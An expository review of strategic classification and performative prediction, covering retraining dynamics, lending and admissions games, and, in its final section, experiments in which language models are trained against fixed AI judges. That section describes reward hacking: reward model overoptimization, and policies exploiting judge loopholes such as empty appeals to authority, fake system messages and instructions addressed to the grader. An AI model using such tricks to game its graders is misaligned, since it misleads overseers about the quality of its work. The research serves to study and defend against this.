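The operator estimates each subject's quality by multiplying the score by a weight, $b$. Subjects inflate their scores in proportion to $b$, because each extra point raises the estimate by $b$. The number $k$ combines the stakes with how easily subjects can move the score.

Zero skill here means average skill. The operator has already subtracted the average inflation, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician did, but can't subtract the differences between people without knowing who has the skill.

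Suppose $k = 1$ and $b = 1$. A person with quality 1 and average skill scores 1, and so does a person with average quality and skill 1. If the operator halves the weight, the second person's score falls to 0.5, while the first person's stays at 1.

The variance of the score is $1 + kb^2$, of which quality contributes 1. The score therefore explains a share $1/(1 + kb^2)$ of the variance in quality. It is most informative when $b$ is close to zero and nobody games it, but then the operator is hardly using it.

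### What retraining does

An operator who starts with data from before anyone gamed the score will find that it matches quality exactly, and will set $b = 1$. Subjects adapt, and the operator retrains, meaning that they refit the rule on data that subjects have already adapted to. A regression on data produced under weight $b$ gives a new weight of

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1 + kb^2}$$

The table follows this process for $k = 1$. The sequence is an illustration built on Frankel and Kartik's equations, since they compare resting points and don't trace the rounds in between. The error is the average squared gap between estimated and true quality, which equals $(1-b)^2 + kb^4$.

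| Round | Weight in use | Error after subjects adapt | Weight the new data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Settled | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.68 |

In round 1 the score still explains half of the variation in quality. But the operator gives it too much weight, and so does no better than someone who ignores it and gives everybody the same estimate.

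The first retraining removes most of the error, but the error doesn't fall steadily after that. Whenever the operator lowers the weight, people game less, the new data look more trustworthy, and the operator raises the weight again. The error rises in round 3, then falls in round 4 to below the level where it eventually settles, so comparing two consecutive rounds can give the wrong idea of whether retraining helps.

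With higher stakes the process may never settle. Near the resting point, a change in the weight moves the next weight in the opposite direction, by $2(1-b)$ times as much. If the resting weight is below 0.5, each swing is larger than the one before. That happens when $k$ is above 4. At $k = 9$ the operator ends up alternating between weights of about 0.87 and 0.13. The error at 0.87 is about 5.2, five times as bad as ignoring the score, and at 0.13 it is about 0.76. (All this assumes that each side adapts fully before the other moves, and slower updates can behave differently.)

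Spence described a similar loop, in which employers revise their beliefs after each wave of hiring and the next applicants respond to the new wages. He studied only the loop's equilibria, "to avoid studying a system in a continual state of flux".

### Using less of the score than the data support

An operator can reduce error by committing to a weight below the settled one, even though the latest data give no reason to change the settled weight. At $k = 1$, committing to a weight of 0.59 gives an error of 0.289, compared with 0.318 at the settled weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that, in their model, the best weight to commit to is always below any positive weight at which retraining could settle.

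They explain this by splitting the error into two parts. One comes from information lost to gaming, and the other from misusing the remaining information by choosing a weight that doesn't fit the data. At the settled weight, the entire error of 0.318 comes from lost information. At a weight of 0.59, lost information accounts for only 0.258, and misuse adds 0.031.

As the weight drops below the resting point, the lost information falls immediately, while the misuse part starts at zero and at first grows very slowly. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.65, for instance, recovers 0.021 of lost information and adds only 0.004 of misuse. So an operator who can't calculate the ideal weight will still gain from setting the weight slightly below the resting point.

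The gain in accuracy is small if skill and quality are unrelated. At $k = 1$ the error falls by 9%. At $k = 9$ the best weight is exactly one third, and the error is 0.56, compared with 0.60 at the resting weight. An operator stuck alternating between 0.87 and 0.13 would have an average error of about 3, but holding the weight fixed at its resting value would remove most of that error. Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight in this case never falls below about 79% of the resting weight, however high the stakes. They therefore recommend a modest discount, which they expect to be larger for features that are easier to game. For example, a credit score should give more weight to the length of a person's credit history and less to how much of their credit they are using now, if the first is harder to change.

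### Why the commitment is hard to keep

When an operator uses a weight of 0.59, the resulting data support a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 once the submissions are in would reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258, but if subjects come to expect 0.74, they game more, and the error rises to 0.37. Keeping 0.59 can look like a mistake to an analyst who considers only the current submissions. An operator who retrains on a schedule will switch to 0.74 without anyone deciding to break the commitment to 0.59.

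Competition makes restraint even harder. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't, and its restraint does little to reduce gaming because borrowers care about their standing with every lender. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the resting point as a prediction of how a competitive market will behave. They suggest that admissions may get less accurate as more colleges compete, because each college will use test scores as fully as the data justify. Google and Amazon are better placed to reduce gaming through restraint, since websites and sellers tailor their gaming specifically to those platforms.

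Employers in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model have the same problem because they compete for workers and so have to pay whatever a submission is worth. A government could flatten the reward instead by taxing later wages. In education, where the submitted work has no value of its own, a small tax of this kind makes society better off overall.

The operator also has to know $k$. In the simplified model, one round is enough to find it: if the operator uses a weight of 1 and the resulting data support a weight of 0.5, then $k = 1$. But this requires knowing the true quality of everyone who was graded, and employers learn this only about the people they hire.

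### Rules that aren't a single weight

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that multiply the score by a fixed weight. An employer could instead set a very high bar that only some applicants face, or run a lottery whose odds improve with the score. Qian and Yu (2026) allow for such rules in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*. Their employer sees credentials and work history, and asks for reports, such as cover letters or take-home assignments, to learn about the rest. Applicants can inflate these reports, and the employer can't see how easily each one can do it. Qian and Yu prove that as this ability becomes more spread out among people with the same credentials, the benefit of using reports shrinks to zero under any rule, and the best policy approaches hiring on credentials alone.

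The result depends on how much manipulation ability varies between people, not on its average level. Suppose ability is spread evenly from 1 to 2. If a new tool widens that range to 1 through 101, reports become nearly useless. If the tool instead lifts everyone to between 100 and 101, the theorem doesn't apply, because people differ no more than before. So whether AI makes reports worthless may depend less on how good the tools are than on how unequally people use them.

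For cases in between, Qian and Yu propose two tracks. The employer hires people with strong credentials without asking for a report, and lets some of those just below the usual cutoff qualify through a demanding report. This captures nearly all the remaining benefit when the spread is large, though only a small share of hires qualify through a report. It also spares the strongest applicants from writing reports that would hardly affect the decision.

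### If good gamers are also good, or bad

Both models so far treat gaming skill as unrelated to quality, at least among people with the same credentials. Frankel and Kartik give examples where that is doubtful. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, which would make the correlation negative. Students from good schools tend to have better test preparation too, which would make it positive. Their formulas give these results for $k = 1$:

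| Correlation between skill and quality | Settled weight | Error there | Best committed weight | Error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| +0.5 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

With a positive correlation, gaming does less harm because the people who inflate their scores most tend to deserve high ones, and commitment adds almost nothing. With a negative correlation, commitment reduces the error by about a fifth. Retraining does badly in this case because gaming narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad subjects. The regression then gives more weight to each remaining point of difference, which encourages more gaming. Frankel and Kartik find an extreme case in which the rule that retraining settles on is barely better than ignoring the score, while the best committed rule is almost perfectly accurate. This happens with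 a correlation close to −1 and a particular level of stakes.

The advice can reverse if the operator values gaming skill itself. A college, for example, may want students who are good at preparing for exams because they will have to take more exams. If gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what the operator is trying to measure, then at $k = 1$ and with no correlation, the operator should put more weight on the score than retraining would.

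*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) tested the effect of higher stakes on a real exam. Brazil's ENEM began as a measure of high schools, so students had little reason to prepare for it. Selective federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, which let the researchers compare similar students who took the same exam with low or high stakes.

The gap in average scores between private and public school students grew by about 10% when the stakes rose, as one would expect if wealthier students bought more preparation. But the correlation between scores and later college outcomes, such as staying enrolled and graduating, went up by roughly 10–30%. It rose even among students in the same college programs, so the exam wasn't just predicting who would get into a better one. (The results for earnings were inconclusive because the students were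 too early in their careers.)

This is consistent with *Muddled Information*, which predicts that high-stakes scores reveal less about what students would have done without the stakes. But an evaluator may care about something else, such as college outcomes. Private school students improved across a wide range of exam skills, and their gains tended to be larger in the skills that best predicted those outcomes. So some of the preparation probably improved students' skills and wasn't just gaming, and the willingness to prepare may be a sign of a good student. The finding is less reassuring about evaluators that people can game without learning anything, such as a résumé screener that responds to hidden text.

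## Theory: what happens when both sides keep adapting

In the retraining example above, the weight settled when stakes were low and swung between two values when they were high. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition under which retraining settles. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Gaming also makes predictions performative, because people change their features in response to the rule.

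### Stable rules and optimal rules

Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result once people have reacted to it. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the penalty for the model's error on a data point $z$, the model's true performance is its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produced, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

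To put numbers on one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, suppose a bank has equal numbers of safer and riskier borrowers. At a neutral interest rate, 70% of the safer ones and 30% of the riskier ones repay. The bank offers better terms to people it expects to repay, so every 10 points of forecast above 50% raises the repayment rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below lowers it by 2. The bank starts by forecasting 70% for the safer borrowers, and 74% repay. It retrains and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% repay. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, and 75% repay.

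The bank could reduce its average squared error slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183, by forecasting 83% for the safer borrowers and 17% for the riskier ones. About 77% of the safer borrowers would then repay, so their forecast would be several points too high. But the error would still fall, because the better terms make repayment more certain and therefore easier to predict. Retraining would undo this forecast, just as it would undo the discounted weight that Frankel and Kartik recommend.

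### When retraining converges

The condition for convergence involves three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The number $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around the best model, and $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model change. If the loss is smooth and strongly convex (meaning that $\gamma$ is above zero), repeated retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

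$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the distance to the stable model after $t$ rounds is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^t$ times the starting distance. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, three rounds remove at least seven eighths of the starting distance. If it is 0.9, removing 90% of the distance can take 22 rounds.

When the condition fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that retraining can also fail when the curvature requirement isn't met, however weakly people react. If the loss is nearly flat, many models fit almost equally well, so a tiny shift in the data can change the retrained model a lot.

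Retraining can also converge to a bad evaluator. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when people react weakly enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the only stable model is the worst possible one, and retraining converges to it if $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$. With one parameter $\theta$, $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so $\theta$ shrinks toward zero. The loss after people adapt is a constant minus $0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. An operator would see the updates shrink and might well conclude that retraining was working.

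Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in a forecast causes a sudden change in the outcome. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites Wisconsin data in which the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme version, students graduate only with help, and the school helps only those whose forecast is 50% or less. If the school retrains only on the latest year's results, a forecast of 100% means no help, so the students don't graduate and the next forecast is 0%. The next students get help and graduate, so the forecast returns to 100%, and the cycle repeats forever.

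Farina and Perdomo propose choosing at random among several models instead of looking for a single stable one. They prove that a random mixture of the models produced by a "no-regret" learning method is close to stable, however people respond. (No-regret means that, over time, the average loss is almost as low as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.) Refitting the school's forecast on all past years is one such method. The forecast then goes 100%, 0%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50% and so on, and the swings die out. The squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, but a forecast of 50% doesn't help the school tell who will graduate.

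### Whoever moves more slowly leads

Performative prediction assumes people react immediately. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption and let the two sides learn at different speeds.

If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can study it and write emails that get through. This is the order of play in the basic theory, where the filter moves first and the spammers respond. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers in effect move first. Beating the current filter is pointless because a new one will replace it almost at once, so they should choose the emails that will do best against the filter retrained on them.

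Zrnic and colleagues call an operator "proactive" if it updates more slowly than its subjects and "reactive" if it updates faster. Their first main theorem is that a proactive operator ends up at the equilibrium where the operator leads, while a reactive one ends up at the equilibrium where the subjects lead. This is because the faster side has time to reach its best response between the slower side's moves. The slower side's payoff from each move therefore depends on that response, and choosing the move with the highest payoff is the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game. By this logic, the developer of an AI model usually leads, since the policy updates thousands of times before anyone revises its reward model.

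The theorem assumes a large gap in speed, a single operator, and subjects who learn well enough to have no regret. A proactive operator can try a slightly altered rule without knowing how people will react, wait for them to adapt, and see whether the error went down. This is slow because the excess error that the theorem allows falls with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, far more than an employer with one or two hiring seasons a year could run.

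### When both sides prefer that subjects lead

Zrnic and colleagues' second main theorem concerns logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. It covers the case where unqualified subjects can shift their features by up to a fixed distance and qualified ones don't manipulate theirs. In that case, both sides do at least as well when the subjects lead as when the operator leads. In simulations, both sides did strictly better with the subjects leading if subjects could shift their features a lot and no more than half of them were qualified. When 90% were qualified, the order of play made no difference.

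Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the reason is easier to see. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1 and all subjects can inflate the feature by up to 2. If everyone inflates it by $m$, the weight that best fits the inflated data is $1/(1+m^2)$, so inflation raises each subject's predicted score by $m/(1+m^2)$.

| Inflation by every subject | Operator's refitted weight | Gain in predicted score | Operator's loss |
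|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When subjects move first, they inflate the feature by only 1, because inflating it further would make the operator trust it so little that the subjects would gain less. When the operator moves first, subjects treat the weight as fixed and inflate the feature by the full 2. The operator foresees this and sets the weight at 0.2. Both sides are worse off than when subjects move first, and the subjects manipulate twice as much.

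Two features of this example limit how far it carries over. The regression has no constant term. With one, the operator could subtract the uniform inflation, as Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician does, and lose no accuracy. (The logistic case is less exposed to this objection, since only unqualified subjects manipulate there.)

The other limit seems more serious. The theory assumes that the subjects act as a group, but a single job applicant has almost no effect on the next version of the screener. Each one therefore gains by inflating as much as possible, and everyone ends up in the bottom row of the table. Groups do sometimes coordinate. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together until the pricing algorithm raises fares, then log back on. Thousands of applicants copying a trick from TikTok are not coordinating in this sense, because each is still inflating as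 much as possible.

A large, long-lived subject can exploit a fast-learning operator without joining a group. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies subjects who accept a worse result today to mislead the operator's learning algorithm and do better later. The paper's remedy is to slow the algorithm down, either by delaying its use of new information or by updating it in batches. Suppose a subject can earn at most 1 per round and values each round at 90% of the one before. If the operator waits 50 rounds before using what it has learned, misleading it is worth at most about 0.05, so the subject will stay close to its best response to the current rule. However, the operator also takes longer to correct honest mistakes.

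### Lenders and borrowers who copy what works

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) reaches a less favorable conclusion about fast retraining. It models many lenders and many borrowers, none of whom plan ahead. On each side, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average, as it would if people copied their more successful peers.

Lenders can be lenient, moderate or strict. Lenient lenders accept everyone, and Couto and colleagues drop them from the analysis because moderate lenders never do worse. Borrowers are either reliable or risky. Reliable borrowers would repay in any case, but they can spend effort to look even better. Risky borrowers would default unless they improve. They can either improve or fake improvement, and faking takes less effort.

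| Lender | Reliable, no extra effort | Reliable, extra effort | Risky, fakes | Risky, improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, and loses money | Accepts |
| Strict | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

A loan is worth 50 to a borrower. Improving or making an extra effort subtracts 5 from that, and faking subtracts 1. A lender loses 50 on a default and earns 10 or 20 on a repaid loan, depending on the run.

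When half of the borrowers are reliable and a repaid loan earns 10, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried leads to the same outcome. All lenders become strict, all reliable borrowers make the extra effort, and all risky borrowers fake and get rejected. Lenders make no errors, but reliable borrowers bear the social burden that Milli and colleagues described.

A second stable outcome exists when the share of reliable borrowers is above $\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$, where $\lambda$ is the loss on a default and $\rho$ is the gain on a repaid loan. In this outcome, all lenders are moderate, reliable borrowers make no extra effort, and risky borrowers fake successfully. With $\rho = 20$, the threshold is about 71%. Couto and colleagues set the reliable share at 85%, so the market can reach either outcome, depending on where it starts. Lenders much prefer the strict outcome, where they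 earn an average of 17 per applicant instead of 9.5. Reliable borrowers prefer the moderate outcome, where they keep the full 50 instead of 45.

Couto and colleagues then changed how fast lenders adapt relative to borrowers. When both adapted at the same rate, 30% of starting points led to moderate lenders and faking borrowers. When lenders adapted five times as fast, 52% did. (These are shares of an even grid of possible starting mixes, so they aren't the odds that a real market would end up there.)

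Once all risky borrowers fake, moderate lenders do better than strict ones as long as more than about 44% of reliable borrowers make no extra effort, because strict lenders turn all of those borrowers away. Reliable borrowers start making the effort when more than 10% of lenders are strict. Suppose 70% of lenders are moderate and 70% of reliable borrowers make no effort. More lenders then become moderate while more reliable borrowers start making the effort, and the outcome depends on whether the share of reliable borrowers making no effort falls below 44% before the share of strict lenders falls below 10%. If both sides adapt at the same speed, it does, and strict lenders start to do better. If lenders adapt five times as fast, strict lenders nearly disappear while most reliable borrowers are still making no effort. Those borrowers then have no reason to start, and lenders continue to accept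 fakes.

### Better detection and advice to rejected applicants

Couto and colleagues also tested two possible solutions in the harder case, where half of the borrowers are reliable and a repaid loan earns 10. In one, moderate lenders detect every fake. About 96% of starting points then lead to moderate lenders, reliable borrowers who make no extra effort, and risky borrowers who improve. This is the best result in the model for everyone except would-be fakers, but it requires perfect detection, which Couto and colleagues consider a very strong assumption.

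In the other, strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change and accept those who really improve. Strict lenders still catch all fakes. When the starting mix is even, all the risky borrowers end up improving, but about 65% of lenders are strict, and reliable borrowers still have to make the extra effort.

If the market starts with mostly moderate lenders and few fakers, it cycles instead. When nearly all lenders are moderate, faking is profitable and spreads, so lenders lose money and become stricter. Faking then becomes unprofitable, and risky borrowers improve. But strict lenders also turn away reliable borrowers who make no extra effort, so lenders become moderate again. At the center of the cycle, 92% of lenders are moderate and 20% of risky borrowers fake. At that point, risky borrowers earn as much from faking as from improving, and lenders earn as much from being moderate as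 from being strict. Couto and colleagues consider the cycle better for both sides than the baseline result, since most lenders stay moderate and most risky borrowers improve.

### Why the two models disagree about speed

Couto and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Zrnic and colleagues because their model has many competing operators instead of one. That probably explains part of the difference. A single lender who becomes strict loses customers immediately, but benefits only after many lenders have done the same and reliable borrowers start making an effort.

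But in the lending model, too, adapting slowly works like committing first. If lenders could commit first, they would choose to be strict and earn 17. If borrowers could commit first, reliable ones would refuse to make the extra effort and risky ones would fake, so lenders would do best to stay moderate, earning 9.5. Fast lenders reach this outcome, which borrowers prefer, more often, much as the first theorem of Zrnic and colleagues would suggest.

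The two models disagree about whether following is good for the operator. In the regression example, subjects who lead hold back because inflating the feature more would make the operator rely on it less. Borrowers in the lending model have no such reason to hold back. When 85% of applicants are reliable and a repaid loan earns 20, moderate lending is profitable even if every risky applicant fakes, so faking never brings a penalty that would make fakers stop. Foresight also contributes to the difference, because Zrnic and colleagues' subjects learn how the operator will react to them, while Couto and colleagues' borrowers only copy what currently works.

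Fast retraining should therefore help an operator whose subjects can foresee, as a group, that heavier gaming will make their scores count for less. The case for it is much weaker when subjects are numerous and uncoordinated, as most job applicants are. Neither model has been tested on data from a real market.

### When people leave

Subjects can also respond to an evaluator by no longer using it. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) models groups of people who don't game the system. A group grows if the system predicts accurately for its members and shrinks if it doesn't.

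If the operator trains once and never updates, the group with the highest initial accuracy eventually takes over. Overall accuracy rises even though the model hasn't changed, because the people who are hard to predict leave. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the operator instead retrains on the current users, and always finds the most accurate model available, every stable outcome still has only one surviving group. A larger group has more influence on the next model, so the model fits it better and the group grows further. Retraining does change which group can survive, since that now depends on the starting mix.

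In these cases an operator who tracked only accuracy would think the evaluator was improving. Losing a group can even hurt the users who remain. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Saig and Rosenfeld treated the original images and their mirror images as two groups. A network trained on an equal mix was 93.5% accurate, versus 92.6% for one trained on a single group. But the mix was unstable, and simulated users drifted toward one group or the other.

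The flaws of real learners sometimes keep groups together. For example, a network may memorize mislabeled training data. If each group's mislabeled examples mostly spoil predictions for its own members, a group that grows too large is served worse, and the mix returns to balance. An operator can also create this effect deliberately by training as if the groups' shares were on the opposite side of the target. If the target is 50/50 and the current mix is 60/40, the operator weights the data as though it were 40/60.

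The theory assumes that everyone benefits from accuracy, but unqualified applicants benefit from mistakes. It fits honest subjects better, such as qualified people who can't or won't fake and who stop applying after a strict cutoff has rejected them several times. It also describes where the process ends up but not how long it takes.

### Tests that come in levels

In a one-off test, a subject who only wants to pass will game whenever gaming is easier than improving. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows how a series of tests can change that. A subject who does well moves up a level and earns more, one who does badly moves down, and one in between stays put.

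The key is that skill lasts and gaming doesn't. Suppose a subject keeps 80% of a skill from one round to the next and values the next round at 80% of the present one. A unit of improvement today leaves 0.8 units tomorrow, which the subject would otherwise have to replace, and that saving is worth 0.64 units today. The effective price of improving is therefore only 36% of the sticker price. In general, with $d$ for the discount factor and $s$ for the share of skill kept, subjects never improve, whatever the tests look like, if

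$$(1 - ds)\,c_{\text{improve}} > c_{\text{game}}$$

If a unit of improvement costs 0.8 and a unit of gaming costs 0.7, the left side is about 0.29 and improvement can be worthwhile. If the costs are 1.5 and 0.4, the left side is 0.54 and no series of tests will make improvement worthwhile.

The spacing of the levels matters too. Huang and colleagues assume that higher levels bring a "leg-up", such as better teaching, which adds to skill. If the thresholds are too close together, subjects can game their way up and then rely on the leg-up. Subjects give up if the thresholds are too far apart, because keeping a place takes constant effort. Huang and colleagues prove that thresholds set where the leg-up exactly replaces the skill that fades can lead subjects to any level by honest effort alone, provided that rewards are high enough and gaming isn't too easy.

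The design is fragile, however. In simulations whose subjects started from real US credit scores, the best series had six levels and nobody gamed it. When the operator overestimated by 10% how much skill people keep, everyone gamed and the operator lost 82% of the design's value. When the operator underestimated it by 30%, the loss was only 0.2%. An operator who isn't sure should therefore assume that people forget quickly, care little about the future, and find improvement hard.

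These subjects plan far ahead, but many people don't. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026), by the same three researchers, considers subjects who look only one step ahead and compares those who never game with those who never improve. If the steps between levels are small enough and gaming doesn't take far less effort than improving, those who never game do better in the long run. But subjects who mostly game and occasionally improve can leave the evaluator less accurate than subjects who only game, because a little real skill lets them reach more levels where they can game.

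### What the models predict

The table lists where the loop ends in each model. "Escalation" means operators become stricter and qualified people have to do more to pass.

| Outcome | Condition | Effect on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Reactions to a change of rule are weak and smooth, with $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ (Perdomo and colleagues) | Errors level off, though not always at a low level |
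| Cycling | Reactions jump at a cutoff (Farina and Perdomo), or strict lenders advise rejected applicants in a market that starts with mostly moderate lenders and few fakers (Couto and colleagues) | Robustness rises and falls repeatedly |
| Escalation | Moderate operators can't detect fakes, and too few subjects are qualified to cover the losses from accepting them (Couto and colleagues) | Few errors, but a heavy burden on qualified people |
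| Tolerated gaming | Moderate operators can't detect fakes, but most subjects are qualified; more likely when operators adapt fast (Couto and colleagues) | High false-positive rate, with no extra burden on qualified people |
| Exclusion | People leave when predictions for their group are poor, and the operator retrains for accuracy on those who stay (Saig and Rosenfeld) | Measured accuracy rises while whole groups disappear |
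| Improvement | Skill lasts, subjects plan ahead, and gaming isn't too cheap (Huang and colleagues), or moderate operators detect fakes (Couto and colleagues) | Grades stay accurate and true quality rises |

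## Experiments: training a language model against a fixed AI judge

In Couto and colleagues' lending model, a trick spreads because borrowers copy whatever works. Training has a similar effect on a language model, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers can study the optimizer's side of this arms race by training a language model against a fixed judge, then grading its answers with a second measure not used in training. If the judge's scores rise and the second measure doesn't, the language model is gaming the judge.

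### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true quality would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a policy for a proxy's score and tracked its gold score.

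Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers to each prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized answers have moved from what the starting policy would write. The gold reward follows

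$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ reward peaks at 1.0 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. If $\beta$ is 0.2 instead, the reward peaks at 1.25, and $n$ is about 1,400 at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

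Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model.

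Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking high scorers then selects for quality and luck in equal parts, so each extra point of proxy reward still brings half a point of true reward on average, however high the score.

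They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, and warned that the curves might break down once models could.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly from preference pairs, so overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model.

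Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Either the data or the distance from the starting policy is the bottleneck, and optimizing past the point where $K$ matches $\log M$ risks overoptimization. A test of the claim about data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

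Under this rule, 500 times as many comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40%, and a developer who wants to double the safe KL divergence has to roughly square the number of comparisons. That makes more data a weak defense against a policy that trains for longer. (They used best-of-$n$ and a similar reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody has yet tested the rule on a policy that training has changed.)

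The more recent experiments mostly use an LLM judge in place of the reward model, and many use a newer training algorithm.

### How group-based training works

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
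4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can change.

In symbols, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. If it accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of them gets about 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. An accepted answer therefore gets a much larger advantage when the judge rejects the rest of its group, even if the judge accepted that answer by mistake.

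### Which flaw a policy finds first

Some LLM judges accept answers that contain no work, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. Developers can test for such flaws before training, but a judge may have a dozen of them, and the test doesn't show which one a policy will exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a flaw's exposure:

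$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that trick. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded tricks per step at the start of training.

In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers made an empty appeal to authority, and the judge accepted 61% of them. With 256 answers per step, the exposure was $256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3$ accepted answers per step. Another 0.59% of answers asserted that they were correct and promised a proof but didn't give one. The judge accepted 90% of those, for an exposure of $256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$. The policy exploited the appeal to authority, starting at step 60. A developer who looked only at the judge's acceptance rates would have worried about the missing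 proofs instead.

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, against seven judges that compared its final answer with a reference answer. They tracked 14 types of trick, including gibberish, fake system messages, and instructions addressed to the grader. The policy came to exploit at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

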